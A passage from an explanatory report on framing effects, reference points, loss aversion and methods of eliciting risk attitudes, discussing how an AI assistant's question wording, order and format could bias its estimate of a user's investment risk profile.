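DeKay suggests that the framing effect that remains when the options are fully described comes from how people hear negations. "400 people will not be saved" may sound milder than "no people will be saved", which makes the sure option look slightly better in the saving frame. In the dying frame, "200 people will not die" is less reassuring than "no people will die", so the sure option looks slightly worse. A model with this adjustment fitted the data well and left no significant framing effect. DeKay had not planned the adjustment in advance, but it also worked on the 2024 data.

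Experiments so far conflict on whether the framing effect disappears when the wording avoids negations by mixing the two vocabularies, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die". Kühberger cites a 2001 experiment by James Druckman in which such wording removed the effect. Gaines also tested a mixed version, and his respondents chose the sure option more often there than in either of the other versions. Nobody has yet found a wording that an assistant could treat as neutral by default.

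In the replication, most people who read complete descriptions took the sure option in both frames. The dying frame made people less cautious but not risk seeking, which complicates the usual summary that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. An assistant that assumed every user would gamble when facing a loss would have been wrong about two thirds of the choices in the dying frame.

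### The reasons that come first

According to query theory, people form a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why would I take the sure option?" and then "why would I gamble?", and recalling reasons in answer to each. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the second harder to recall, so the option considered first ends up with more support. Saving 200 lives for certain is attractive, so people who read that description tend to start with reasons for the sure option, whereas people who read that 400 will certainly die tend to start with reasons for the gamble.

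Researchers can observe the order in which people think of reasons for each option by asking them to type their thoughts one at a time before choosing, then mark which option each thought supports. They can also change that order by telling people which option to give reasons for first.

Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers. The frame changed the order of people's reasons, with an effect size of 0.34, and the order and content of those reasons explained part of the frame's effect on choices. When experimenters changed the order in which people thought about the options, the framing effect fell from 0.92 to 0.39. This drop is the important result because the descriptions of the options stayed the same. The 0.92 is not a new estimate for the disease problem, since the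 papers also covered choices between sooner and later rewards and between options with several features.

This matters for an assistant that opens with "What worries you?", because the question asks for reasons to be cautious before any others. A new user with $10,000 to invest might answer "losing money I'll need later", and that thought could crowd out reasons for accepting some risk. The user's next answers would then look more cautious than if the assistant had first asked "What are you hoping for?" If the assistant asks everyone about their worries first, many new users' answers will shift in much the same direction, and its customers will seem unusually cautious.

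The same question could have the opposite effect on the user whose account has fallen to $9,000. That user's first worry may be never getting the $1,000 back, which is a reason to take the long shot. The opening question can therefore make one user's profile too cautious and another's too bold. The meta-analysis doesn't cover conversations with assistants, but this follows if query theory is right about the effect of order.

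An assistant could instead ask for reasons on both sides before asking for a choice, and record which side it asked about first. Randomizing the order across users would also let it measure how much its questions shift their answers. Asking in the less natural order for a given frame should weaken the frame's influence but, judging by the remaining 0.39, won't eliminate it.

### When the wording carries information

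Some researchers think it is often wrong to treat framing effects as errors. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe them as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Kühberger similarly argues that they show how well adapted human judgment is, and that it is a mistake to treat them as proof of irrationality.

In ordinary conversation, a speaker who could say either "200 will be saved" or "400 will die" usually has a reason for choosing one. A doctor who talks about survivors probably thinks the treatment is worth having. A colleague who mentions a project's 30 percent chance of failure rather than its 70 percent chance of success is probably giving a warning. Listeners who notice the choice are using evidence that the numbers alone don't provide. In an experiment, the wording provides no such evidence because the researcher assigned it at random, but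 participants don't know that.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and thinks a rational person can value an act differently under two descriptions while knowing that both refer to the same act. In one of his examples, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter as following the will of the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child, and each description brings out a different reason for or against the act. Kühberger is less sure that this extends to cases like the project described as 70 percent success or 30 percent failure, where it is hard to name a reason that one description contains and the other lacks. The disease problem looks more like this kind of case.

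The view that wording carries information is plausible for many everyday conversations, but it doesn't make a user's answer a good measure of their risk attitude. Suppose an assistant describes a cautious fund as "protecting" savings, and the user sensibly takes this as a recommendation and agrees. The user is responding to the assistant's apparent advice, so if the assistant records the agreement as evidence of their risk attitude, it is recording an effect of its own framing. This problem gets worse the more users trust the assistant's wording, even if they have good reason to.

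Users also choose how to frame their requests, and an assistant can use that wording to infer their reference points. If a user asked to "win back" $1,000 and the assistant kept only a neutral restatement, it would lose the best clue to the user's reference point.

### Which users are affected

If some people were reliably prone to framing and others immune, an assistant could test each user once and correct only the answers that needed it. Researchers have looked for such a trait for decades, expecting framing to influence people who rely on intuition more than people who like to think things through. Kühberger reports scattered significant findings but no consistent link with thinking styles, attitudes to risk or the main dimensions of personality. Age has at most a small effect. In David Mandel and Irina Kapler's *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), the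 frame predicted people's preferences, but none of the measures of thinking style did.

Skill with numbers is the most promising exception. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008), Ellen Peters and Irwin Levin asked people to choose between options and to rate each one separately. The ratings almost completely accounted for the choices of highly numerate people. Among less numerate people, the frame had a large effect on choices beyond what the ratings explained. This suggests that the two groups arrive at choices differently, but it doesn't show that highly numerate people are immune to framing, since a frame can also change the ratings. Kühberger considers the influence of numeracy on framing small overall.

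People's susceptibility to framing may depend more on their circumstances than on their character. Framing effects tend to be larger when people have to answer quickly than when they have to deliberate. The same user could be more susceptible when answering a phone notification than when filling in a form at home.

The classic experiments can't show which people the wording affected, because each participant sees only one frame. A student who chose the sure option in the saving frame might have chosen it in the dying frame too, yet Kühberger describes the roughly 75 percent who chose as predicted in 1981 as having shown the effect and the rest as not having shown it. Researchers also can't infer the missing answer from the one a person gave. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* (2015) found that an individual's choices about gains did not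 predict their choices about losses.

DeKay warns against applying comparisons between groups to individuals. With complete descriptions, people in his data took the gamble in 25.0 percent of choices in the saving frame and 34.9 percent in the dying frame. If the same people had made the choices in both frames, between about 10 and 60 percent of their answers could have differed while producing these averages. At the upper limit, 35 percent of answers would have moved towards the gamble in the dying frame and 25 percent away from it. In that case, an assistant that subtracted the average effect from every answer would push a quarter of them further in the wrong direction.

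An assistant that tests one user with both gain and loss wordings, repeating the test to allow for random error, has to keep the two versions apart. A user who notices that they are the same question may repeat the first answer, which would hide any framing effect.

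## Where the reference point comes from

Prospect theory's formulas need a reference point, but the theory doesn't supply one. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, trace the problem to 1952, when Harry Markowitz proposed measuring gains and losses from "customary wealth" and admitted he had no formula for it. In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman listed aspirations, norms and comparisons with other people among the things that can influence the reference point.

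The user whose account has fallen from $10,000 to $9,000 could plausibly measure gains and losses from at least five reference points. These include the current $9,000, the past peak of $10,000, the $10,500 they expected to have by now, and a goal such as $12,000 for a deposit on a flat. If the assistant offers a guaranteed $9,100 as an alternative to a risky fund, that could also become the reference point. A balance of $9,500 would be a gain relative to $9,000 or $9,100 and a loss relative to any of the others.

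### Expectations as the reference point

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people measure gains and losses against what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the money makes them richer than before. Someone who misses a concert they expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither of them saw it.

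In their model, the utility of an outcome c to a person who expected r is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

Here m(c) is the ordinary satisfaction from the outcome, and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss that depends on how far it differs from the expected satisfaction. People may have expected a gamble G rather than a single outcome. The model then compares each possible outcome of the option F with each outcome they expected:

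U(F | G) = average of u(c | r), with c drawn from F and r drawn from G.

The simplest version sets m(c) equal to c and counts gains once and losses λ times. Suppose λ is 2, and a person who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 receives $50. That is a gain of $50 relative to $0 and a loss of $50 relative to $100, so its utility is 50 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 50 = 25.

The same person's attitude to a gamble depends on what they expected beforehand. For the equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000, the model gives these results:

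| What the person expected | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| a sure $1,500 | $1,417 | $83 |
| the gamble | $1,500 | $0 |
| whichever option they choose | $1,250 | $250 |

The last row applies when people decide long before they learn the outcome, and so have come to expect whatever they chose. Their reference point is then the gamble itself, so they have a one in four chance of getting $2,000 when they expected $1,000, and a one in four chance of the reverse. An even gamble is therefore worth its average minus ¼(λ − 1) times the gap between its two payoffs. An assistant that ignored expectations would estimate this person's ρ at about 1, 0 or a little over 3, depending on the row, although λ is 2 in all of them.

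Kőszegi and Rabin's follow-up article, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, concludes more generally that expecting to take a risk makes people less averse to it. An assistant's forecasts could have this effect. If the assistant tells a user to expect wide swings in their account, the user may accept a risk that would alarm someone it had told to expect steady growth.

Early experiments on the theory gave mixed results. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) say they think this is because the experimenters assumed that everyone is loss averse. Gain-seeking people, who weigh gains more than losses, should react to a change in expectations in the opposite way to loss-averse people, which can hide the effect in the average. The team therefore measured the gain-loss attitudes of 1,524 people before changing their expectations.

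In one experiment, 500 people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they did. Changing the odds of the $20 left the reward for working unchanged, yet people offered to do about 26 percent more when the $20 was likely than when it was unlikely. More loss-averse people tended to respond more strongly to the change in odds, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that gain-seeking people will offer to do less when the $20 is likely, but on average they offered slightly more.

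In the other experiment, 1,024 people received an object, such as a thermos, and could swap it for another. Some faced a 50 percent chance of having to swap regardless of their choice. Gain-seeking and loss-averse people did react to this chance in opposite ways. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations are an important part of the reference point but probably not all of it.

### Which reference points people use

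Baillon and colleagues compared six possible reference points. They asked 139 students and employees at the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices between pairs of gambles. Each person had a one in three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and the mean winnings of those who did were more than half the average weekly wage. The researchers then fitted a version of prospect theory in which the reference point was one of the unknowns.

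One of the six reference points was the highest amount a person could guarantee. In a choice between a gamble that pays 100 or 0 with equal probability and one that pays 75 a quarter of the time and 25 otherwise, the second guarantees at least 25. Someone who uses 25 as the reference point sees 75 and 100 as gains and 0 as a loss. A bolder person might use 75, the smaller of the two gambles' top prizes, and see 25 as a loss too.

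| Reference point | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|
| what they already had | 30% |
| the best amount they could guarantee | 30% |
| the gamble itself, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model | 20% |
| the smaller of the two top prizes | 10% |
| the gamble's expected value | 6% |
| the most likely payoff | 1% |

The fitted model correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices the researchers had held back. People gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 percent of the time, so a model with a better list of reference points might not have predicted many more.

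The low share for expectations may not carry over to long-term saving. Participants made 70 unrelated choices in about half an hour, so they had little time to form expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin intended this version of their model for outcomes that arrive long after the decision. The share also depends on whether the expectation-based rules include probability weighting. When Baillon and colleagues removed it, the share using the gamble itself fell to 10 percent and the share using the best guaranteed amount rose to 44 percent. They did not test goals or earlier balances, so we can't tell from their results how many people in the user's position would use $10,000 as their reference point.

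The second row of the table matters most for designing questions, because an assistant decides which amounts a user can guarantee. If it adds a risk-free option paying $300, some users will start to see $200 as a loss. For experiments that mix gains and losses, Baillon and colleagues suggest including in every choice an option whose worst outcome is zero. People who count from the best guaranteed amount will then count from zero, like those who count from what they have.

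### After a win or a loss

If people keep measuring gains and losses from an earlier balance, the shape of the value function suggests that they will take more risk after a loss and less after a win. Experiments often find the reverse. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) found that people took more risk after a win, as if they were playing with the casino's money. After a loss they usually took less, unless the bet gave them a chance to win back what they had lost.

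The first result makes sense if people haven't yet absorbed their winnings. Someone who is $300 up but still measures from where they stood before the win sees a $100 loss as a smaller gain, so they don't give it the extra weight of a loss. The second result fits the long shot in the opening case. The same user might well refuse an even bet to win or lose $200, which couldn't recover the $1,000. An assistant that offered only one of these bets would conclude that the loss had made the user reckless if it chose the long shot, or timid if it chose the even bet.

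Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, offered another explanation for the conflicting results. He found that people avoid risk after a realised loss, when the money has left the account, but take more risk while the loss exists only on paper. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Participants could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die, and a correct number paid seven times the stake. After the third throw, the researchers settled up with half the participants and left the others' results on paper.

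Participants with a paper loss bet 16 cents more on the last throw than those with a realised loss, compared with 38 cents more in Imas's experiment. The 16-cent gap was not statistically significant, but the 22-cent gap after gains was. In two further experiments with 304 people, Merkle and colleagues found no significant gap when the bet was symmetric or when it offered a likely small win against an unlikely large loss. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference for the second kind of bet. The effect may therefore be limited to long shots.

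*Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* examines investors whose fund holdings were sold without their choosing it. They reinvested 83 percent of the money on average if the sale brought a gain, but only 40 percent if it brought a loss. When an assistant sells a losing fund to buy a similar one, even this routine swap could change how much risk the user wants next. It would be safer not to update the user's risk profile from answers given just after a sale.

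### One bet or a hundred

The reference point also depends on how often a person restarts their count of gains and losses. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson reported offering a colleague a 50-50 bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take 100 such bets.

Loss aversion can explain this. With λ at 2.25 and the other features of prospect theory left out, a single bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5, so the colleague should refuse it. Two bets give a one-in-four chance of winning $400, a one-in-two chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. Someone who counts only the combined result values them at 100 + 50 − 112.5 = 37.5 and should accept. Someone who counts each result separately values the same two bets at −25.

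Further bets make an overall loss steadily less likely:

| Number of bets | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing money overall | 50% | 25% | 17% | 5.8% | 0.044% |

A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the colleague would lose money only by winning 33 or fewer. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, give it as 1 in 700, which is too high, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference. They think people should be nearly risk neutral about modest stakes, because a lifetime contains thousands of such decisions and the good and bad results largely cancel out.

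Most people don't see how favourable the combined bet is. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that 43 percent of coffee shop visitors would take a single bet and 66 percent would take a hundred. Among undergraduates, the share fell from 77 percent for one bet to 50 percent for a hundred. In a similar experiment with real money, 49 percent of undergraduates accepted 150 favourable bets. On average they put the chance of an overall loss at 1 in 4, when it was about 1 in 300. When the researchers showed the possible totals in a picture, 90 percent accepted. An assistant that asked the question only in words would have recorded many of these people as risk-averse when they had misjudged the risk.

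Rabin and Bazerman's argument applies only to bets that are largely independent and that a person can afford to lose. Twenty technology shares tend to fall together, so an assistant can't treat them as twenty separate coin flips. The argument also wouldn't justify betting a user's rent money.

### How often investors look, and how often they decide

Shares resemble Samuelson's bet because they rise on average but often fall over short periods. An investor who checks every day sees many more losses than one who checks once a year, so a loss-averse investor who checks often may hold fewer shares. Economists call this myopic loss aversion.

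Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published the standard experiment in 1997. In each of nine rounds, students could bet part of their money on a one in three chance of winning two and a half times their stake. Those who bet and saw the result every round staked about half their money, while those who bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result staked about two thirds.

Some later studies suggested that the effect appears only in such artificial settings. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, tested this online with more than 2,000 participants and found that the effect persisted with realistic investment returns. *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions* compares retail traders' behaviour in the laboratory with two years of their actual transactions. The traders showed myopic loss aversion in the laboratory, which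 helped predict their real trading but didn't fully explain it.

In the 1997 design, students who saw their results less often also made fewer decisions, so either difference could have explained the effect. Schwaiger and colleagues varied the two separately in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2025). In two large studies, the effect came mainly from how often people could change their investments, not from how often they saw returns.

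If that holds for users of trading agents, hiding the daily balance would have little effect. Asking the user to confirm every trade could matter more, since each request is a new decision in which the user may measure gains and losses from today's balance. Confirmations are still useful, but a user may refuse a series of trades only because the assistant asked about each one separately. The assistant could ask once a quarter how much risk to take overall, and use confirmations only to check that a trade fits the answer.

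### How large is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 came from a study of 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites two reviews with lower estimates. A review of 33 studies of consumer brand choice put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and a review of 17 studies of financial gambles put it at 1.31.

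These differences are large enough to change a prediction. In the simple calculation above, a person takes Samuelson's single bet if λ is below 2. An assistant would expect a typical user to refuse the bet at a λ of 2.25, barely accept it at 1.955 and readily accept it at 1.31.

Critics also doubt that loss aversion is as general as textbooks suggest. David Gal has argued that inertia better explains many of the findings, such as people's reluctance to trade away what they own, and some experiments have shown no loss aversion when the stakes are small. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied with evidence of loss aversion in five samples, though its size varied. An average loss aversion coefficient near 2 is compatible with both positions, since the people averaged can include many who aren't loss averse.

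Many people seem to be gain-seeking. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classed about a quarter of their participants this way, and they cite a study that found up to 59 percent in the general population. Estimates for individuals are imprecise. After each person made 30 choices in the transcription experiment, the researchers could confidently classify 39 percent as loss averse and 11 percent as gain-seeking, but couldn't classify the other half. An assistant that asks three or four questions is unlikely to classify its users more reliably.

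Loss aversion measured in one setting also does not reliably predict loss aversion in another. People's loss aversion in the transcription task correlated at only 0.09 with their loss aversion in money gambles, although earlier studies comparing different measures had found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. The estimate also depends on the reference point. In Baillon and colleagues' data, the median loss-aversion coefficient λ was 2.24 among people who used the best guaranteed amount as their reference point and 0.50 among those who used the smaller top prize.

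### How a question sets the reference point

An assistant can suggest a reference point without meaning to. Suppose an account has fallen 12 percent, from $10,000 to $8,800, and the user needs $12,000 in it today to be on course for retirement. The assistant wants to know whether to hold cash or buy a fund that is equally likely to leave the account at $7,600 or $10,000. Both options average $8,800. With the 1992 parameters, the same user would value the fund as follows:

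| Opening question | Reference point it suggests | Sure balance as good as the fund | ρ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much could you stand to lose?" | $8,800, the current balance | $8,530 | 3.3 |
| "What balance do you need at 65?" | $12,000, the balance needed today | $8,940 | −1.7 |
| "You are down 12%, what now?" | $10,000, the earlier balance | $9,020 | −2.8 |

The user would give up $270 of average payoff to avoid the fund's risk when asked what they could stand to lose, but would pay $220 more than the fund's average value to own the fund when reminded of the 12 percent fall.

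The calculation assumes that users adopt the reference point each question suggests. Some will keep their own, but people do pick up reference points from questions. Baillon and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which participants thought aloud while choosing between a guaranteed length of life and a gamble on a longer or shorter one. They most often spoke of gaining or losing years relative to the guaranteed option, which they knew only from the question.

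A reference point can also reflect a real need. If the user can't retire until the account reaches its target, falling short has consequences however the question is worded. The assistant could ask what would change if the balance at 65 were a tenth below the target. The target belongs in the risk profile if the user would have to put off retirement, but if little would change, it is probably just a number that the original question brought to mind.

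## How the format of a question shapes the answer

Even when a question includes no target or earlier balance, the amounts on offer, their order and the way the user has to respond can each change the user's answer, and so the risk attitude that an assistant infers. Common elicitation methods differ in all three.

### Six ways to ask

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) introduced the most widely used price list. Participants see ten rows and choose between two gambles in each. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is 10 percent in row 1 and rises by 10 points per row, so row 10 is a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. Most participants begin with A and switch to B further down. The researcher counts how many times each participant chose A, the safer option.

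Consider someone who makes six safe choices, taking A in row 6 and B in row 7. A person with ρ = 0.5 would do this. Their utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff, which gives:

Row 6: A = 0.6√2.00 + 0.4√1.60 = 1.354, B = 0.6√3.85 + 0.4√0.10 = 1.304
Row 7: A = 0.7√2.00 + 0.3√1.60 = 1.369, B = 0.7√3.85 + 0.3√0.10 = 1.468

Other values of ρ produce the same pattern. To find the lower limit, the researcher looks for the ρ that makes A and B equally good in row 6:

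0.6 × 2.00^(1−ρ) + 0.4 × 1.60^(1−ρ) = 0.6 × 3.85^(1−ρ) + 0.4 × 0.10^(1−ρ)

The solution is about 0.41. The same equation for row 7 gives 0.68, so six safe choices imply a ρ between 0.41 and 0.68. The other common answers convert as follows:

| Safe choices | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | −0.49 to −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.97 to 1.37 |

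One careless answer therefore moves the estimate by about 0.3. Some people also switch back from B to A, which no single value of ρ can explain. In Holt and Laury's first task, 28 of 212 people did so.

A certainty-equivalent list keeps the gamble fixed and varies a sure amount. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a list with 20 rows. Each row offers a choice between an even chance of $300 or nothing and a sure payment, which rises from $0 to $190 in steps of $10. Someone who chooses the gamble when the sure payment is $100 or less, and the sure payment when it is $110 or more, has a certainty equivalent c of about $105. For this gamble, ρ = 1 − ln 2 / ln(300/c), which gives 0.34. The formula gives a ρ below 1 for any c above zero, because anyone with a ρ of 1 or more would prefer any sure payment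 above zero to a gamble that might pay nothing. The list would therefore underestimate the caution of a very risk-averse user.

A menu of gambles takes only one answer. The version that Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman made popular, with the payoffs that Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, used, has five gambles with even odds. The ranges of ρ follow from comparing each gamble with its neighbours:

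| Gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | €4 or €4 | €6 or €3 | €8 or €2 | €10 or €1 | €12 or €0 |
| ρ | above 2 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.38 | below 0.20 |

The menu is quick and easy to understand, but it can't separate risk-neutral users from risk-seeking ones, because both pick the last gamble. The second gamble covers such a wide range of risk attitudes that choosing it reveals little about a moderately cautious user.

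The bomb task replaces stated probabilities with a picture. The user sees 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb, and the computer collects one box per second until the user presses "Stop". Each box is worth 20 cents, but the user loses everything if the bomb is among the boxes collected. The bomb goes off only at the end, so that an early explosion doesn't cut the answer short. A user who stops at k boxes has a (100 − k) percent chance of keeping the money, and the best stopping point implies

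ρ = 1 − k / (100 − k).

A risk-neutral person stops at 50 boxes, and a person with ρ = 0.5 stops at about 33. The computer keeps collecting boxes until the user stops it, so someone who reacts slowly or looks away will seem bolder than they are. Like the certainty-equivalent list, the task can't measure a ρ of 1 or more.

The general risk question asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how prepared they are to take risks. They don't need to calculate anything, but their answer doesn't provide a value for ρ. Crosetto and Filippin cite evidence that the answer explains only about 6 percent of the variation in paid choices between gambles. A user who answers 4 might be thinking of motorcycles or comparing themselves with a reckless brother, and an assistant can't tell which from the number alone.

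Investment firms mostly use questionnaires to match what they offer to each customer's risk profile, as European and American rules require. A typical form asks about income, savings, when the customer will need the money and how they would likely react to a 20 percent fall. It then adds up the points and assigns a portfolio based on the total. Suppose a form has five questions worth up to 5 points each. A wealthy young customer who hates losses might score 5, 5 and 5 on the financial questions but 1 and 1 on the questions about attitude. A customer with average finances and a taste for risk might score 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both total 17 and get the same portfolio, because the form adds the ability to bear losses to the willingness to bear them. When Britain's financial regulator reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools in 2011, it found weaknesses in nine that could lead to flawed results.

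### When random answers look like an attitude

Every one of these methods turns an answer into a risk attitude, even if the user wasn't paying attention. Someone who tosses a coin for each of Holt and Laury's ten rows makes five safe choices on average. A risk-neutral person makes four, so the coin tosser looks slightly risk averse. The apparent attitude depends on how the researcher built the list:

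| Method | Average random answer | Apparent ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury price list | 5 safe choices | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| Chance of $300 against $0 to $190 | switch near $95 | about 0.4 |
| Chance of $300 against $110 to $300 | switch near $205 | about −0.8 |
| Menu of five gambles | gamble 3 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Bomb task | 50 boxes | 0 |

The second and third rows differ only in the range of sure payments, yet the same inattentive user would seem cautious on one list and fond of risk on the other. A list from $55 to $245 would make this user look risk neutral, because it has as many amounts below the gamble's $150 average as above it.

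Most users are only occasionally careless. Suppose a person would make s safe choices on the Holt and Laury list if they were careful, but answers a share e of the rows at random. They will then make

(1 − e) × s + e × 5

safe choices on average. If e is 20 percent, someone who should make four safe choices makes 4.2, and someone who should make eight makes 7.4. Random error therefore makes the first person look more cautious and the second less cautious. Averaging repeated answers to the same list would reduce the scatter but leave this shift in place.

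Some methods of measuring risk attitudes make random answers look risk averse, and others make them look risk seeking. This bias has misled researchers who wanted to know whether people with higher cognitive ability take more risk. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 correlations between cognitive ability and risk aversion from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The overall correlation was −0.03, too close to zero to show a relationship. They then grouped the correlations by the direction of each method's bias. The average was −0.10 for methods biased toward risk aversion, 0.01 for methods biased toward risk seeking, and 0.02 for balanced methods.

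Their explanation is that people with lower scores on ability tests make more errors, and that those errors look like caution when the list is unbalanced. In their full model, the predicted correlation was 0.26 lower for a list where the gamble always has the higher average payoff than for one where it never does. The number of questions and the type of ability test made no clear difference.

The evidence that errors can look like risk aversion is stronger than the evidence that they can look like risk seeking. If errors look like risk seeking on some lists, less able people should appear bolder there, and the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion should be clearly positive, but the simple average was only 0.01. The article's table of studies also misclassifies the list from $0 to $190 as biased towards risk seeking, although the text correctly explains that it is biased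 towards risk aversion. However, a more direct test supports the explanation. In 2016 Ola Andersson and colleagues used two lists deliberately unbalanced in opposite directions. People with lower cognitive ability made more random choices, which made them look risk averse on one list and risk seeking on the other.

An assistant could repeat this mistake with any group of users who make more errors, such as people answering late at night or in their second language. If its list made random answers look cautious, the assistant would put many of them into low-risk funds for no good reason.

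### What a list does to its rows

People may also favour the middle of a list because it looks like a reasonable compromise. In an experiment with 550 people, researchers changed which amounts sat in the middle of several price lists, and people's choices shifted towards the new middle. Random answering, which Simonsohn suspects in Oprea's data, is a different process but also pulls the estimate towards the middle. Users would tend to put a lower price on a gamble if an assistant showed them sure amounts centred on $100 rather than $200.

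People can also answer a question differently when it is one row in a list than when they see it alone. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. Their explanation depends on how participants are paid. Researchers usually pick one row at random and pay only for that one, so in a list of 20 rows, the choice of a "sure" $100 has only a 5 percent chance of deciding the payment. People who especially value certainty may no longer see the $100 as certain, and so may be more willing to gamble.

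Alternatively, a list may help people work out what they want, and people facing an isolated choice may play safe because they are unsure. If people gamble more because of random payment, the list distorts the attitude that matters for a single real decision. If the list helps people think, their answers to it may be the better guide for an assistant.

Many online forms prevent contradictory answers by letting the user choose only the row at which to switch. This makes the data tidier but hides confusion. A user who tossed a coin for each of Holt and Laury's ten rows would give consistent answers only about 1 percent of the time, so a form that asked about each row separately would expose nearly all such users. A form that allows only one switch would give them all an estimate of ρ that looks as reliable as anyone else's.

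Holt and Laury found that people who switched back usually had only a few stray answers on either side of a clear dividing point. Excluding them typically changed the average number of safe choices by less than 0.2, so a researcher interested in averages can tolerate some confusion. But an assistant needs to identify which of its users are confused, and a format that forces a single switch removes that information.

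A simpler list can reduce confusion without hiding it. In *Safe options and gender differences in risk attitudes*, Crosetto and Filippin (2023) gave 179 people a version of the Holt and Laury list and another 165 people a version that replaced the gamble in option A with a sure amount. In the original format, 15.6 percent either switched back from B to A or never chose B, even when it paid more for certain, compared with fewer than 4 percent in the version with sure amounts. Comparing a gamble with a fixed sum is probably easier than comparing two gambles.

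### The options on offer

Adding a very safe option can make people more cautious even if they don't choose it. Lim and Silvio Ravaioli tested this on 55 people, who chose between two gambles with even odds, one riskier than the other (Lim, 2020, *Essays in Decision Theory*). The safer gamble might pay $9 or $6, and the riskier one $15 or $3. Some rounds included a third option, either much safer or much riskier than the other two. The researchers made this option less attractive so that people would still usually choose one of the original two.

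People took the safer gamble in 63 percent of the original pairs. When a very safe option was present, they took it or the safer gamble 73 percent of the time. Adding a very risky option made no significant difference.

The new option's own appeal could explain part of this increase, since people chose it 11 percent of the time, but the changes in individual answers show that it doesn't explain all of it. When people had first chosen the riskier gamble in the original pair, they switched to the safer gamble in that pair in 40 percent of cases after the very safe option was added. When they had first chosen the safer gamble, they switched to the riskier one in only 9 percent of cases. Adding a sure $5 should not make a gamble between $9 and $6 better than one between $15 and $3, but it seems to have had that kind of effect.

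The very safe option may have become the reference point for some people, as the guaranteed amounts did in Baillon and colleagues' experiment. But the effect was small when Lim and Ravaioli expressed it as a risk attitude. The fitted ρ was 0.92 with the very safe option, compared with 0.87 across all the data. Many choices still changed because the experiment had made the original gambles nearly equal in appeal.

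Crosetto and Filippin's larger experiment, with 1,085 people, gives less support for a general effect. Replacing option A with sure amounts barely changed the average number of safe choices, from about 5.9 to 6.0, but it widened the gap between men and women from 0.31 to 0.58 safe choices. In the bomb task, men and women both stopped at an average of between 46 and 47 boxes. When the researchers guaranteed that the first 25 boxes were safe, women's average stayed the same and men's rose to almost 50. Removing the sure option from the menu of gambles didn't eliminate the gender gap in that task, and a combined analysis of all three tasks found no significant effect of safe options on the gap. An assistant shouldn't assume that a safe option makes everyone more cautious, but it should avoid comparing users who saw different sets of options.

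The range of gains and losses on offer also affects how loss-averse people appear. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject 50-50 gambles between winning one amount and losing another. When the gains went up to $40 and the losses only up to $20, the answers implied loss aversion. The loss aversion disappeared when both ranges were the same, and reversed when the losses went up to $40 and the gains only up to $20.

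Walasek and Stewart think people judge an amount by how it ranks among others they have seen recently. If losses range up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss and a $20 gain each rank about halfway up their range. Someone who judged by rank alone would find them equally large, and a researcher would record a λ of 2. With the ranges swapped, the researcher would record a λ of 0.5 for the same person.

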